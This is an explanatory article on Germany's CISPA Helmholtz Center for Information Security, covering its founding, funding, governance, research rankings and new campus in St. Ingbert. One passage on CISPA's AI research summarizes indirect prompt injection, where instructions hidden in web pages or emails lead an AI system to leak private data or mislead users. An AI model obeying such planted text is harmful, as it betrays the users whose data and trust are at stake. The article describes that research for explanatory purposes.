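# CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security: founding, growth and role

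## How did a university project become a Helmholtz center, and who pays for it?

The CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security is a public research center in Saarbrücken, the capital of the German state of Saarland. Its scientists work on cybersecurity, privacy and trustworthy artificial intelligence, on subjects from cryptography to how people behave when they use secure systems. It began in 2011 as a project at Saarland University with a temporary federal grant. It has belonged to the Helmholtz Association since 2019 and had 705 staff at the end of 2025, according to its annual accounts (*Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*). The computer scientist Michael Backes led it from the beginning until 2026.

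The Helmholtz Association is Germany's largest research organization outside the universities. Its large centers, funded mainly by the federal government, work on energy, health, space and other fields that need long-term investment. When CISPA joined, the association had 19 centers, more than 39,000 employees and an annual budget of about €4.5 billion, according to the association's *Helmholtz adds 19th member Center*. Members receive institutional funding, which is regular public money for running a center, whether or not a particular project wins a grant.

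A competence center has no such security, because it is a university research group funded by a federal project grant with a fixed end date. CISPA's sister center in Darmstadt, for example, had funding from October 2011 to September 2015, according to TU Darmstadt's *EC SPRIDE*. Such a group can hire doctoral students and postdocs for the length of the grant, but it can hardly promise anyone a long-term career.

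### The grant of 2011

The federal research ministry (BMBF until 2025, BMFTR since) wanted to concentrate German research on IT security in a few places. Early in 2011 it chose Karlsruhe, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken (Karlsruhe Institute of Technology [KIT], 2011). The three centers would together receive €17 million for an initial four years, according to a KIT press release from October (KIT, 2011).

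Saarbrücken's share was €5.6 million, compared with €7.6 million for Darmstadt and €4 million for Karlsruhe, according to BMBF's March 2014 flyer *Competence Centres for IT Security Research*. In it, the ministry also assigned each center a specialty. Darmstadt was to build security into software at the design stage. Karlsruhe was to protect whole applications, such as a power supply, instead of their separate parts. Saarbrücken was to analyze how secure existing and new systems are and develop tools to make them safer. CISPA then stood for "Center for IT-Security, Privacy and Accountability"; the present name keeps the acronym but no longer spells it out.

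Spread evenly over four years, the grant comes to €1.4 million a year, about a fortieth of the institutional funding CISPA received in 2025.

In January 2016, after the first four years, the ministry renewed its funding for the Karlsruhe center for at least another four, as KIT's *Bundesregierung fördert Zentrum für Cybersicherheit* (2016) reported. CISPA's federal funding must have continued too, since CISPA was still one of the three competence centers in February 2017. KIT's *Cybersecurity in Germany* (2017) describes how the three centers' directors gave the research minister, Johanna Wanka, a position paper on the state of cybersecurity that month.

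### Backes and the choice of Saarbrücken

Backes, a native of Saarland, took a position in Saarbrücken around 2004 and held the university's chair of information security and privacy when he became CISPA's director. A biography from CISPA's first years, nextconf.eu's *Michael Backes*, credits him with more than 130 publications and MIT's TR35 award for researchers under 35. He was also a fellow of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. In December 2013 he was spokesman for four Saarbrücken professors who won a Synergy Grant of roughly €10 million from the European Research Council (ERC) for research on protecting Internet users from spying and fraud while exposing perpetrators. Meyer zu Tittingdorf (2013), in *Towards a better Internet*, called it the EU's highest-endowed research award. The sum was nearly twice the ministry's grant to CISPA, but the professors came from three institutions,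 so the money was not CISPA's alone.

In *We research every aspect of information security*, a Helmholtz Association interview from the time of the admission, Backes said he wanted to design systems that make general attacks impossible. A virus scanner, by contrast, works from a list of known attacks, so attackers and defenders keep reacting to each other. Similarly, he wanted researchers to be able to learn from the medical records of thousands of patients without anyone finding out who has which illness. He also said that parts of the center's analysis software were checking every app in Google's Play store for security problems around the clock.

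The ministry had made funding for any competence center conditional on an existing regional core of research, a condition Saarbrücken could easily meet. Saarland University's *Jahresbericht des Präsidiums 2015* lists two Max Planck institutes (one for informatics, one for software systems), the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and the Leibniz Center for Informatics at Dagstuhl, all grouped around the university's own computer science department. Backes said this strength in computer science arose because Saarland University was one of the first to separate the subject from mathematics and then made outstanding appointments.

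Saarland's government publicly pushed the project at every stage. Its head, Minister-President Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, announced the new center herself, and her government chose the center's first site. During the transition, CISPA researchers Sorge and Marnau wrote in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Förderung der elektronischen Verwaltung im Saarland* that both the state and federal governments supported the plan. How hard the state lobbied in Berlin beyond this can only be guessed.

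Saarland adopted a financial plan in 2015 with drastic cuts for its university, and thousands of students and staff marched through Saarbrücken in protest. Because the federal government pays nine tenths of a Helmholtz center's running costs, creating one was a cheap way for the state to keep and enlarge one of the university's strongest fields. Wanka publicly cited CISPA's scientific performance and international reputation, but the division of costs probably mattered as well.

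### From institute to company, 2017 to 2019

The first announcement came in February 2017. On 15 March, Kramp-Karrenbauer told the press that the federal government and Saarland would set up a Helmholtz center for IT security in Saarbrücken, that CISPA would merge into it, and that Backes would be its founding director (Ruffing, 2017, *Largest research centre for IT security comes to Saarbrücken*). In October the competence center had 140 staff, according to *Das neue Helmholtz-Zentrum lockt IT-Experten ins Saarland* (Saarland Informatics Campus, 2017). That month the state government decided to build on the university campus, next to the existing CISPA building (Ruffing, 2017, *The location for the future Helmholtz Center is set!*). However, the main building now under construction is in the neighboring town of St. Ingbert.

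Members of the Helmholtz Association are separate legal bodies, so a university institute cannot join as a center of its own, and the founders needed a company. On 13 December 2017, Backes, Kramp-Karrenbauer, Franziska Broer for the Helmholtz Association and Wolf-Dieter Lukas for the federal research ministry signed the founding documents (Ruffing, 2017, *We · are · founded!*). The company's name included "i.G.", short for *in Gründung* ("in formation").

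In spring 2018 the young company passed a scientific evaluation, conducted in consultation with a transfer committee, which was a key requirement for admission (Helmholtz Association, 2018). Siegfried Dais, a physicist and former deputy chairman of the engineering company Bosch, chaired the Helmholtz commission that discussed the admission. He joined CISPA's supervisory board five years later (Michely, 2023, *Dr. Siegfried Dais joins Supervisory Board of CISPA*). On 11 September 2018 the existing centers voted to admit CISPA (Ruffing, 2018, *Helmholtz Center for Information Security (CISPA)*).

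CISPA kept some ties to the university after the separation. According to CISPA, Backes and the university's president signed an agreement on 9 November 2018 on how the two institutions would work together from January. CISPA's Helmholtz membership began on 1 January 2019.

By then the center had about 200 employees, and the Helmholtz Association expected it to have up to 800 when it reached full capacity in 2026. The announcements of 2018 and 2019 mention a sound financial framework agreed with the ministry and the state, but give no budget figure.

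### Where the money comes from

The federal government pays 90 percent of CISPA's institutional funding and Saarland pays 10 percent. Each year the center's managers draw up a budget plan and agree on it with both governments. The federal and state parliaments fix the amounts in their budgets, and the two governments then issue grant notices. CISPA draws the money as it needs it to pay bills, rather than in one annual payment, and keeps little cash in the bank.

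CISPA also receives third-party funding, which its researchers win for particular projects from ministries, research councils, the EU or companies. Most other Helmholtz centers receive their basic funding through program-oriented funding, in which the association sets priorities among its research topics and distributes the money accordingly. CISPA has stayed outside this system so far because it was still growing, and the two governments adjusted its budget each year instead. An international panel reviewed the center in 2025 to prepare for its entry into the system.

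The figures below come from the 2025 accounts and from CISPA's *Jahresabschluss und Lagebericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2024*, which also includes the figures for 2023.

| € million, except staff | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional funding | 38.8 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
| Federal project grants | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Other project grants | 4.4 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| All grants | 46.3 | 56.7 | 67.0 |
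| Staff costs | 32.4 | 41.1 | 48.9 |
| Other operating costs | 8.2 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Carried over into the next year | 14.3 | 12.4 | 18.2 |
| Staff (head count) | 542 | 652 | 705 |

CISPA's income in 2025 was €67.1 million. Institutional funding made up €56.3 million, of which the federal government paid €50.6 million and Saarland €5.6 million, as the 90/10 rule requires. Project grants added €10.7 million, with €3.8 million from the federal government and €6.9 million from other funders. Other income was about €0.1 million.

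Of this money, CISPA put €5.3 million into assets, mainly computers, software and office equipment, and passed €1.5 million on to others, mainly partners in shared projects and a joint fund of the Helmholtz Association. That left €60.3 million for running costs. Salaries and other staff costs were €48.9 million, or 81 percent, and other operating costs were €11.4 million. The year's profit was zero, as it always is, because CISPA records any expense that grants and other income have not yet covered as a claim on public funds.

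Third-party money made up 16 percent of all grants in each of the three years. CISPA's researchers won more project money every year, but basic funding grew about as fast, so the center's dependence on its two governments has hardly changed.

Saarland alone pays for the Research Campus in St. Ingbert, through deposits into the company's capital, so the grants above do not include the construction money.

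### Money that moves between years

German public budgets normally run by the calendar year, but Helmholtz centers may carry part of their institutional funding into later years. CISPA carried €18.2 million from 2025 into 2026, almost a third of a year's institutional funding. For a technical reason, this amount is higher than the basic funding the center had left unspent.

Funders such as the EU often pay for a project in advance, and CISPA must spend this cash before it draws on its institutional funding. Suppose an EU project brings in €1 million in December for work that starts the next year. CISPA spends the cash on ordinary salaries and rent, and draws €1 million less from the two governments. The undrawn €1 million carries over to the next year, when CISPA needs it for the project. This is how €6.7 million of the €18.2 million arose. In 2024 the amount carried over fell because researchers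 used up earlier advances.

Late funding decisions explain another part of the unspent money. Since 2023 CISPA has had extra money for a program on core computer science, cybersecurity and trustworthy AI, about €9.8 million in 2025. The committee of funders did not decide until June 2025 to make the program permanent, at a reduced €7.35 million a year from 2026. Until then the managers could not safely offer long contracts, and some of the money stayed unspent. Large reserves are also risky, because the funders have set quotas for them and can cut later grants if a center exceeds its quota.

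### Did the center reach its size?

CISPA had 140 staff in October 2017 and about 200 a year later. It had 542 by the end of 2023, 652 in 2024 and 705 in 2025. The forecast for 2026 was "up to 800", but growth slowed from 110 people in 2024 to 53 in 2025. At the 2025 rate, CISPA would have about 760 staff in 2026.

CISPA had an average of 655 employees in 2025, including 114 student assistants. If the planners of 2018 meant only regular staff, the gap between planned and actual staffing is considerably wider. At the end of 2025, 43 senior scientists led research groups; seven had joined during the year and five had left. A few groups work outside Saarland, in Hanover, Dortmund, Stuttgart and Munich.

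The budget does not suggest a quick rise to 800 either. The 2026 budget plan provides for €79 million, including €59.2 million for staff, but CISPA expected its institutional funding to level off that year as its first growth phase ended. In March 2026, its managers wrote that the number of staff paid from institutional funds would also level off without a prompt decision on further growth.

On 2 June 2026, the federal research ministry and Saarland agreed to increase CISPA's funding permanently by around €45 million a year. According to *Major funding decision* (Klöckner, 2026), the money will start in 2029 or 2030, and only if it can be included in the Helmholtz Association's regular funding structures. It would raise CISPA's institutional funding by about 80 percent compared with 2025.

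### Who decided what before summer 2026

CISPA is a gGmbH, a non-profit limited company, whose shareholders are the federal government and Saarland. The fullest account of its internal organization, which has three levels, is CISPA's *Bericht zum Public Corporate Governance Kodex des Bundes*, a report for 2024 under the federal code for companies in which the government has a stake.

The shareholders set the rules of procedure for the company's managers, who run the center on their own responsibility. The two managers were Backes, the founding director and chairman, and Kevin Streit, who was in charge of administration. They were jointly responsible for the company. In 2025 Backes was paid a salary of about €533,000 and Streit about €143,000.

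The supervisory board sits between the two levels. It checks whether the managers act lawfully, sensibly and economically, and it decides on general research goals and basic financial questions. The founders wrote the board into the company's articles, although German law did not require one. Lukas, who had signed the founding documents for the ministry, chaired it in June 2019 (Ruffing, 2019, *Meeting of the Supervisory Board*). The membership lists for 2024 include Saarland's minister-president, Anke Rehlinger, as deputy chair, but no chair. In November 2025 the board elected Karl-Eugen Huthmacher, a former state secretary in the federal research ministry, as chair (Michely, 2025, *Karl-Eugen Huthmacher elected Chairman of the CISPA Supervisory Board*). At the end of 2025 the board's eight unpaid members included Rehlinger, a department head of the Federal Office for Information Security,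 a Microsoft manager and Dais.

The two governments thus own the center, fund it and sit on its board. This gives them tight formal control, but the board met only twice in 2024. The federal code recommends a meeting every quarter, but allows two or three a year for companies with institutional funding if supervision does not suffer. CISPA argued that supervision did not suffer because the budget plan and the grant notices set the year's finances in advance, large deviations are rare, and the managers send the board a written report every quarter and extra reports when needed. The board also had no audit committee. CISPA attributed this partly to the board having first convened only in December 2018, and partly to the articles of association, which allow only temporary committees.

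The argument for two meetings is reasonable for budgets, but it has little bearing on risks that never show up as a deviation from plan, such as the unwanted transfer of knowledge to a foreign state. The center's safeguards against such risks were still new. CISPA published a code of conduct in spring 2024, set up an internal channel for whistleblowers, and offered its staff an online course on export controls together with DESY, another Helmholtz center. Software for checking names against sanctions lists was still out to tender.

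## Where does CISPA stand in German security and AI research?

CISPA resembles a large university department with very little teaching. It has more than 40 research groups, and the senior scientist who leads each one decides what the group works on. CISPA sorts its research into six areas:

- **Algorithmic Foundations and Cryptography:** the mathematics behind encryption and secure computation.
- **Trustworthy Information Processing:** privacy and reliability when computers handle data, including in machine learning.
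- **Reliable Security Guarantees:** methods for proving that a system is secure.
- **Threat Detection and Defenses:** finding attacks, tracing their origin and stopping them.
- **Secure Connected and Mobile Systems:** phones, networks and computer-controlled machines.
- **Empirical and Behavioral Security:** how users, programmers and administrators deal with security in practice.

Around 2020, CISPA had only 22 senior scientists and five research areas, which did not yet include cryptography, according to *New cooperation on cybersecurity research* by L3S, a research center in Hannover.

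Two papers from 2019 give an idea of the range of CISPA's research. Both appear in *CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security*, the French research institute EURECOM's list of CISPA papers at the main security conferences. In one, Nils Ole Tippenhauer and his co-authors attacked the step in which two Bluetooth devices agree on an encryption key, and made the devices agree on one that is easy to guess. In the other, Katharina Krombholz and her co-authors studied what ordinary users and professional administrators believe HTTPS, the encryption of web traffic, does.

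### How the groups work

CISPA hires young group leaders on a five-year tenure track, a trial period that can lead to a permanent post. CISPA's *Tenure-Track Faculty in Trustworthy AI (f/m/d) 2026/2027* offers each new leader three full-time research posts for the whole period, paid from the center's basic funding, and a budget for expenses. In return, the leader teaches one course per semester on a subject of their choice. Pay starts at about €6,800 a month before tax.

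In the fifth year, CISPA evaluates the leader's research, the group they have built, the third-party funding they have won and their service to the scientific community. Those who pass receive a permanent contract, equivalent to an endowed full professorship. Those who fail get one more year to find another position. CISPA also does a mid-term evaluation, so the result should rarely be a surprise.

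In the traditional German system, a young scientist often works for years under a professor who controls the staff and budget. At CISPA, a group can start work before winning any grants, but grants still matter because they count in the tenure evaluation.

CISPA teaches jointly with Saarland University because it is not a university and cannot award degrees. Together they offer two bachelor's programs and one master's, according to CISPA's *Cutting-edge research for a secure digital future*. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Security and Cryptography* dates the bachelor's degree in cybersecurity to 2014. Some CISPA faculty, such as Cas Cremers, are also professors at the university. The courses probably also help CISPA find doctoral students.

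### The branch in Hannover

CISPA's branch in Hannover grew out of a mid-2020 agreement with Leibniz University Hannover. It focuses on usable security. People ignore protections they find confusing or annoying, so researchers in this field adapt the technology to its users instead of expecting users to become experts.

The branch is legally part of CISPA. The state of Lower Saxony helped set it up, and CISPA and the university began by jointly appointing Sascha Fahl, who had been a professor in Hannover since 2019. They also planned a junior group on industrial security for early 2021, L3S reported. In a 2022 paper, for example, Fahl and his co-authors examined how people at an entire university had used email encryption over 27 years.

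The arrangement gave CISPA an established researcher who did not have to move to Saarland, and it gave Lower Saxony a share in a federally funded center.

### Two examples from AI research

AI now accounts for a large part of CISPA's output. According to its homepage, CISPA researchers had 53 papers at the three main machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML) and 65 at the four main security conferences from mid-2025 to mid-2026. But the machine-learning conferences accept far more papers, so CISPA's share is much smaller there than at the security conferences.

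The best-known example is a February 2023 paper by Kai Greshake and five co-authors that described indirect prompt injection. Three of the co-authors, Sahar Abdelnabi, Mario Fritz and Thorsten Holz, were at CISPA. People already knew that users could talk a chatbot into breaking its rules. The paper showed that an attacker can manipulate an AI system without talking to it, by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the system later reads for someone else. The system may then obey the hidden text as if the user had written it, for example by passing on private data or giving the user false information.

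In early 2023, few products let a language model read outside material. In 2026, AI agents read email, browse the web and run programs, so the same trick can do more damage. Developers train models to ignore planted instructions and often make agents ask for permission before risky steps. These measures lower the risk but do not remove it, because a model still receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. CISPA is still hiring researchers to work on this problem, and its call for new AI faculty lists the security of AI models and autonomous agents first. Fritz has since joined the scientific panel of the EU's AI Office.

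The newer example concerns AI training data. In November 2026 CISPA announced that Adam Dziedzic had won about €1.5 million from the European Research Council for a five-year project on where the data in generative AI comes from and where it goes (idw's *ERC Starting Grant für Adam Dziedzic* (2026)). Training data can include copyrighted books and pictures, and models sometimes memorize individual items and reproduce them almost unchanged. More and more AI-made content also ends up in the training data of later models, which can reinforce their errors.

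Dziedzic wants to measure how much a model has memorized and to prove whether its developers used particular data. CISPA researchers have worked on the second question for years. *ML-Leaks*, a 2019 paper by Ahmed Salem, Fritz, Michael Backes and others, describes membership inference, or working out from a model's behavior whether a given record was in its training data.

One picture or paragraph usually reveals very little, so Dziedzic plans to combine weak signals from many items. Suppose a model is more confident about items it has seen in training, by a tenth of the normal variation between items. That difference is too small to detect in one item, but averaged over 1,000 independent items, it is about three times the random error, which is fairly strong evidence. Where possible, he also wants to add digital watermarks to data, including marks that remain detectable in a model trained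 on it. Authors and publishers could then check a company's statements about its training data.

### The evaluations of 2022 and 2025

The Helmholtz Association commissions a review of each center's research quality and strategy every seven years, according to idw's *CISPA Rated „Outstanding!“ in All Categories by International Review Panel*. The international panel that reviewed CISPA had members from Cornell, ETH Zurich, KU Leuven, the University of Washington and other universities. They read a detailed report and visited Saarbrücken from 4 to 6 June 2025.

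The panel rated CISPA "outstanding" on all three criteria used to judge its six research areas: scientific achievements and impact, originality and potential for innovation, and international reputation, according to Klöckner (2025) in *CISPA Receives Top Rating in International Helmholtz Evaluation 2025*. This is the highest grade on the Helmholtz scale, reserved for global leaders whose work has broad influence on their field. The panel evaluated the center's new program on trustworthy AI separately, gave it the same grade, and found that CISPA has globally unique conditions for studying trustworthy AI as a whole.

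An interim evaluation in 2022 had also gone well. CISPA speaks of "excellent results" but gives no grades for it.

The 2025 result is good evidence of scientific quality, since the reviewers came from universities that compete with CISPA. However, the public account of the review is CISPA's own summary, which mentions no criticism. The panel also looked at international collaborations, but a top grade for research is weak evidence of how well a center protects its knowledge. Fifteen months later, auditors concluded that CISPA had not protected its data sufficiently (Rhein-Zeitung's *Prüfer* (2026)).

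### Is CISPA the world's leading center?

On its homepage, CISPA calls itself the world's leading research center for cybersecurity, while the Helmholtz Association calls it one of the leading institutions.

CISPA supports its claim to a leading position mainly with CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science institutions by their publications. In January 2021, the center announced for the first time that it was number one in the world for computer security and cryptography combined (Ebelshäuser (2021), in *CISPA world leader in Computer Security*). In summer 2026, its homepage still listed it as first in computer security.

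CSRankings counts only papers of at least six pages at a few selective conferences. For security, it includes CCS, IEEE S&P, USENIX Security and NDSS, and for cryptography, CRYPTO and Eurocrypt. Each paper is worth one point, divided equally among all its authors. If a paper has five authors and one of them is on CISPA's faculty, CISPA gets 0.2 points. Doctoral students and postdocs add no points for their institution, because the database includes only full-time faculty who can supervise doctoral students on their own.

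To combine several fields, the site adds one to an institution's points in each field, multiplies the results and takes the nth root, where n is the number of fields (CSRankings' *FAQ*). For security and cryptography this gives:

score = √((security points + 1) × (cryptography points + 1))

CISPA's first place in the combined ranking required strength in both security and cryptography. An institution with 100 points in security and 3 in cryptography would score about 20, while one with 35 in each would score 36.

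The method is open, and it is hard to manipulate by adding authors to a paper. But it leaves out a lot:

- **Influence.** CSRankings ignores citations, because researchers can inflate them by citing each other. A forgotten paper therefore counts as much as a famous one. The differences are huge: in *Normalized Top-100 Security Papers*, the top paper, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, has almost 70 times the average citations for its year. The paper on indirect prompt injection earned CISPA no points at all, since it appeared at a workshop.
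- **Size.** The site adds up points and does not divide them by the number of researchers. This favors CISPA, whose group leaders concentrate on security and related subjects, over a university department that has to cover all of computer science.
- **History.** All of a scientist's past papers count for their current employer, as EURECOM points out. This is how CISPA could lead a ranking of papers since 2011 only two years after becoming a Helmholtz center.

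The last point can also work against CISPA. Holz has moved to the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum, according to the Bochum research cluster CASA, and under this rule his papers count towards his new institute. Backes left CISPA in September 2026 (Rhein-Zeitung's *Gründungsdirektor Backes verlässt das Cispa* (2026)). He co-authored 78 of the 179 CISPA papers on EURECOM's list, so CISPA may well lose points once CSRankings records his departure.

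EURECOM's rival ranking counts papers at the same four security conferences but does not reassign them when an author changes jobs. It covers papers up to 2022 and places CISPA seventh in the world and first in Europe. The University of California, Berkeley leads with 245 papers, followed by Carnegie Mellon with 238 (EURECOM). However, CISPA's total includes papers from as early as 2006, five years before the center existed.

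The leaders are entirely different in a much broader count. *Key trends in global cybersecurity research*, by ETO, a US project that tracks research worldwide, covers about 210,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. The Chinese Academy of Sciences published the most, with 2,257. CISPA published 1,030 conference papers from 2018 to 2024, so it would be unlikely to lead such a ranking, but it does not try to publish as much as possible.

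The blog post *A few thoughts on CSRankings.org* (2017) warns that researchers adapt their careers and publications to whatever a ranking measures. CISPA advertises its first place, so it has an obvious incentive to adapt its research in this way.

On this evidence, CISPA is one of the strongest institutions in the world for academic security research, and probably the most productive in Europe at the top conferences. It leads the world by one reasonable measure, but not by others. It has no comparable position in AI as a whole. According to Ngo (2026), *China’s Tsinghua University named world’s best for AI*, the top ten for AI in CSRankings in January 2026 consisted of seven Chinese institutions and one each from the US, Singapore and South Korea.

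### CISPA and its German neighbors

Germany has several other large institutions for IT security, and they differ more in their tasks than in their subjects.

| Institution | Main task | Size | Main funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISPA, Saarbrücken | Long-term research on security, privacy and trustworthy AI | 705 staff at the end of 2025 | Federal government and Saarland |
| ATHENE, Darmstadt | National center for applied cybersecurity | Over 650 staff in five institutions | Federal research ministry and the state of Hesse |
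| Fraunhofer SIT, Darmstadt | Applied research and services for clients | One of ATHENE's five members | Public basic funding and contracts |
| Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, Bochum | Basic research | At least four directors | Federal and state governments |
| Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Bonn | Protecting government networks, setting standards, issuing warnings | More than 1,500 staff | Federal budget |

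Like CISPA, ATHENE grew out of a competence center founded in 2011, in its case in Darmstadt. It became a national research center on 1 January 2019, the day CISPA joined the Helmholtz Association. ATHENE belongs to the Fraunhofer Society, Germany's organization for applied research, and links two Fraunhofer institutes with three universities. Unlike CISPA, it has no separate company for its researchers.

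One of the two institutes, Fraunhofer SIT, offers certificates, consulting, software development and licenses. A company that wants its product tested would more naturally go there than to CISPA. But the division is not strict. A Darmstadt team led by the cryptographer Johannes Buchmann developed XMSS, a digital signature designed to withstand quantum computers. It became an international standard in 2018 after 15 years of work.

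The Max Planck Institute in Bochum, founded in 2019, is closest to CISPA in its research. Bochum also has a long tradition in the field. In 2019 its Horst Görtz Institute had the most papers of any European institution in EURECOM's ranking (CASA's *HGI Number 1 in Europe in the Computer Security Ranking 2019*). CISPA has since overtaken Ruhr University Bochum, which is now third in Europe (EURECOM's *Ruhr-University Bochum*).

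The BSI is an authority and research is only a small part of its work, so it does not compete with CISPA. Unlike CISPA, it can turn findings into technical rules. The two have close ties. The BSI has had an office on the Saarbrücken campus since 2021, which works mainly on the security of AI systems, and a BSI department head sits on CISPA's supervisory board.

ATHENE calls itself the largest research center for IT security in Europe, but whether it is depends on whom one counts. Its figure of over 650 covers people with different employers at five institutions. CISPA's staff all work for one company, but they include administrators and more than 100 student assistants. CISPA is thus the larger single employer, though ATHENE may have more researchers in its network.

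## What is being built in St. Ingbert, and how does CISPA support startups?

Two neighboring complexes are to be built in St. Ingbert. The Research Campus, for CISPA's own staff, has been under construction since April 2026. The Venture Campus, for startups and other companies, was still at the planning stage when CISPA presented it in February 2026. The figures below come from CISPA (2026) for the Research Campus and mostly from CISPA (2025) for the Venture Campus, which was then called the Innovation Campus.

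| | Research Campus | Venture Campus |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Former Neumann works | Old freight station, a few meters further east |
| Builder | Peter Gross Bau, a regional construction company | Peter Gross Bau |
| Who pays | Saarland, up to €350 million | Peter Gross Bau and other regional partners |
| Size | About 28,000 m² of floor space | Not announced |
| Planned workplaces | 900 to over 1,000 | About 600 |
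| Opening | End of 2028 | Not announced |

### Why CISPA is leaving Saarbrücken

CISPA first planned to expand at its main site in Saarbrücken. On 10 March 2022, it laid the foundation stone for an extension next to the main building, with a data center, a dining hall and offices for about 170 people. The federal government and Saarland paid for the extension, and CISPA expected to complete it by fall 2023, according to *Extension building for CISPA* (Theobald, 2022). The center needed the space because its growing staff were spread over several locations. The extension was also meant to be the first part of a larger campus around the main building, with test halls, a guest house and perhaps a daycare center.

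In 2023 CISPA changed its plans and announced that all its staff would move to St. Ingbert by 2027. Klöckner (2023) reported this that August in *“CISPA❤️St. Ingbert” beckons visitors to Alte Schmelz on September 16*. In its announcements of the move, CISPA does not mention a later use for the Saarbrücken extension.

The company Peter Gross had already bought the new site, the four-hectare former works of Präzisionstechnik Neumann, a precision engineering firm that stopped production there in early 2016. In August 2022, Peter Gross still wanted to use the site for services, quiet businesses and housing, according to Stadt St. Ingbert's *Aufstellungsbeschluss sowie Offenlage des Bebauungsplanes Nr. 1004.01 "Campus Süd"* (2022), a paper the town administration wrote for the council.

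The existing building rules did not allow for a research campus, so the town had to adopt a new development plan. Stadt St. Ingbert's *Bebauungsplan Nr. 1004.01 "Campus Süd"* (2024) describes the main problems:

- **Pollution:** Decades of metalworking had contaminated the soil and groundwater, in places heavily. In August 2023 Saarland's environment office ordered Peter Gross to clean up the worst spots. The town expected this work to take until the end of 2024.
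- **Traffic:** The state road authority found the first traffic study inconclusive. A second study showed that two junctions on the main road could not handle the extra cars from the Neumann site and the nearby Alte Schmelz, and recommended traffic lights. Many residents had also objected, mostly because of traffic.
- **Woodland:** About 1.5 hectares legally counted as forest, although the trees had only grown there since a complete clearing in 2009. The administration advised the council to give priority to jobs.

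The council was due to vote on the plan on 25 September 2024. In December, the federal government and Saarland signed a funding agreement for the building and its operation. In January 2025 construction was "about to begin", according to CISPA's *A milestone for Saarland* (2025), but the foundation stone was not laid until 30 April 2026.

CISPA had thus promised the move by 2027 before the site had a development plan or secure funding. Still, most of the delay came after the agreement of December 2024. The schedule allows 32 months from the foundation stone to completion, so if construction had started right after the agreement, it would have ended in August 2027. At the ceremony, St. Ingbert's mayor, Ulli Meyer, praised how quickly the project had moved from approval to foundation stone. Most of the 16 months between the agreement and the ceremony therefore probably went into design and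 permits.

### What Saarland gets for €350 million

The Research Campus consists of four buildings. Cosuno's *Project description*, an undated text for interested construction companies, describes them most fully. The main building is a ring, with scientists' offices along its inner and outer sides and meeting rooms between them. A second building contains workshops, a test hall with a five-ton crane, and a security area with its own offices. A third connects the two and has the reception, a cafeteria, a lecture hall, showrooms and two data centers. The fourth is a parking garage with 215 spaces for cars, about one for every four workplaces, and 178 for bicycles.

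CISPA gives the floor space as 28,000 m², but *CISPA Campus St. Ingbert Saarbrücken*, a page by the architects HPP, gives 70,000 m². HPP's figure is the gross floor area, which includes walls, corridors, technical rooms and the garage. CISPA's figure is presumably the usable space. The maximum price, including taxes, ancillary costs and the first equipment, is €12,500 per square meter by CISPA's figure and €5,000 by HPP's.

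HPP's client is the company Peter Gross NM, not CISPA. It seems, then, that the developer orders the buildings and CISPA takes them over, paying with capital from the state.

Saarland takes the money from its Transformation Fund, which holds €3 billion to restructure the state's economy. The campus could use almost 12 percent of the fund. About €2.5 billion of the fund is borrowed. German states may take on such debt only in an emergency, and Saarland cited the war in Ukraine, which it said had made industrial change in the state faster and more expensive.

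The state's audit office, the Rechnungshof des Saarlandes, examined the fund in *Sondervermögen „Transformationsfonds für den Strukturwandel im Saarland“* (2024), published a few weeks before the agreement on CISPA. It warned that emergency loans are suitable only to a very limited extent for projects lasting several years. Under a 2023 ruling by the Federal Constitutional Court, a government must in principle spend such loans in the year for which parliament has declared the emergency. If the emergency ends while a project is still running, the remaining costs must come from the regular budget. The warning was general, but a campus that takes until the end of 2028 is clearly such a project.

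### The failed plan for the ironworks

The idea of a campus for companies dates from 2019, before the move. In October 2020 Saarland's government chose the Alte Schmelz, a historic ironworks in St. Ingbert, over 30 other sites. It set aside €20 million and hoped to add EU regional funds (Ebelshäuser, 2020, *CISPA Innovation Campus to be located in St. Ingbert*). On its project page, CISPA later gave the state's share as €25 million and promised more than 800 jobs.

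CISPA and the town wanted to run the project through a joint development company, owned equally by both. The company would look for tenants, help founders and coordinate investors. Stadt St. Ingbert's *Absichtserklärung zur gemeinsamen Entwicklung des CISPA Innovation Campus St. Ingbert* (2021) summarizes the letter of intent, which went to the council for approval in December 2021. CISPA would name one managing director to oversee turning research into products, and the town would name another to oversee attracting companies. CISPA's own bodies still had to approve its stake.

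CISPA had described securing the land as one of the company's core tasks, but under the letter of intent, gwSaar, the state's business development company, would buy it instead. Buying the land proved to be the hardest part.

Stadt St. Ingbert's *CISPA Innovation Campus* (2024), a draft contract between the town and gwSaar, explains why. Other businesses were still working on the site:

- **Brück,** a steel trader, sold its land of about 2.2 hectares to gwSaar in April 2023 but stayed on as a tenant. It had 27 months to leave, counted from the day gwSaar found it another site. After that, gwSaar had four years to clear and prepare the land.
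- **Meiser,** a metal company with about 0.8 hectares, refused to sell because moving would have cost too much. The contract therefore set no date for its land.

If gwSaar had found a new site for Brück in January 2025, the land could have remained unfit for building until spring 2031. The draft allowed work on the rest of the site to start first, but that part was mainly old buildings that needed renovation or already had other users.

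In April 2025 the state removed "CISPA" from the project's name, apparently without asking the others involved. The opposition CDU criticized the change, according to *CDU criticizes name change* (Ground News, 2025), a summary of a Saarbrücker Zeitung report. Later that year CISPA announced that the state had dropped the 2019 concept. It gave no reason, but the problems with the land would have been sufficient grounds for the decision.

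### Is the Venture Campus the old Innovation Campus?

Backes looked for private money instead. In October 2025 CISPA presented Peter Gross Bau as the developer of a new Innovation Campus. The company had bought the old freight station for the campus and would pay for the buildings together with regional partners. The partners wanted to present finished plans before the end of the year.

In February 2026 the private project of October 2025 reappeared as the Venture Campus, one half of a "CISPA Campus". According to CISPA, the Venture Campus "continues the plans of the former CISPA Innovation Campus". It has the same purpose as the 2019 project, but a different site and different investors. It is also smaller, with 600 workplaces instead of the 800 jobs promised at the ironworks.

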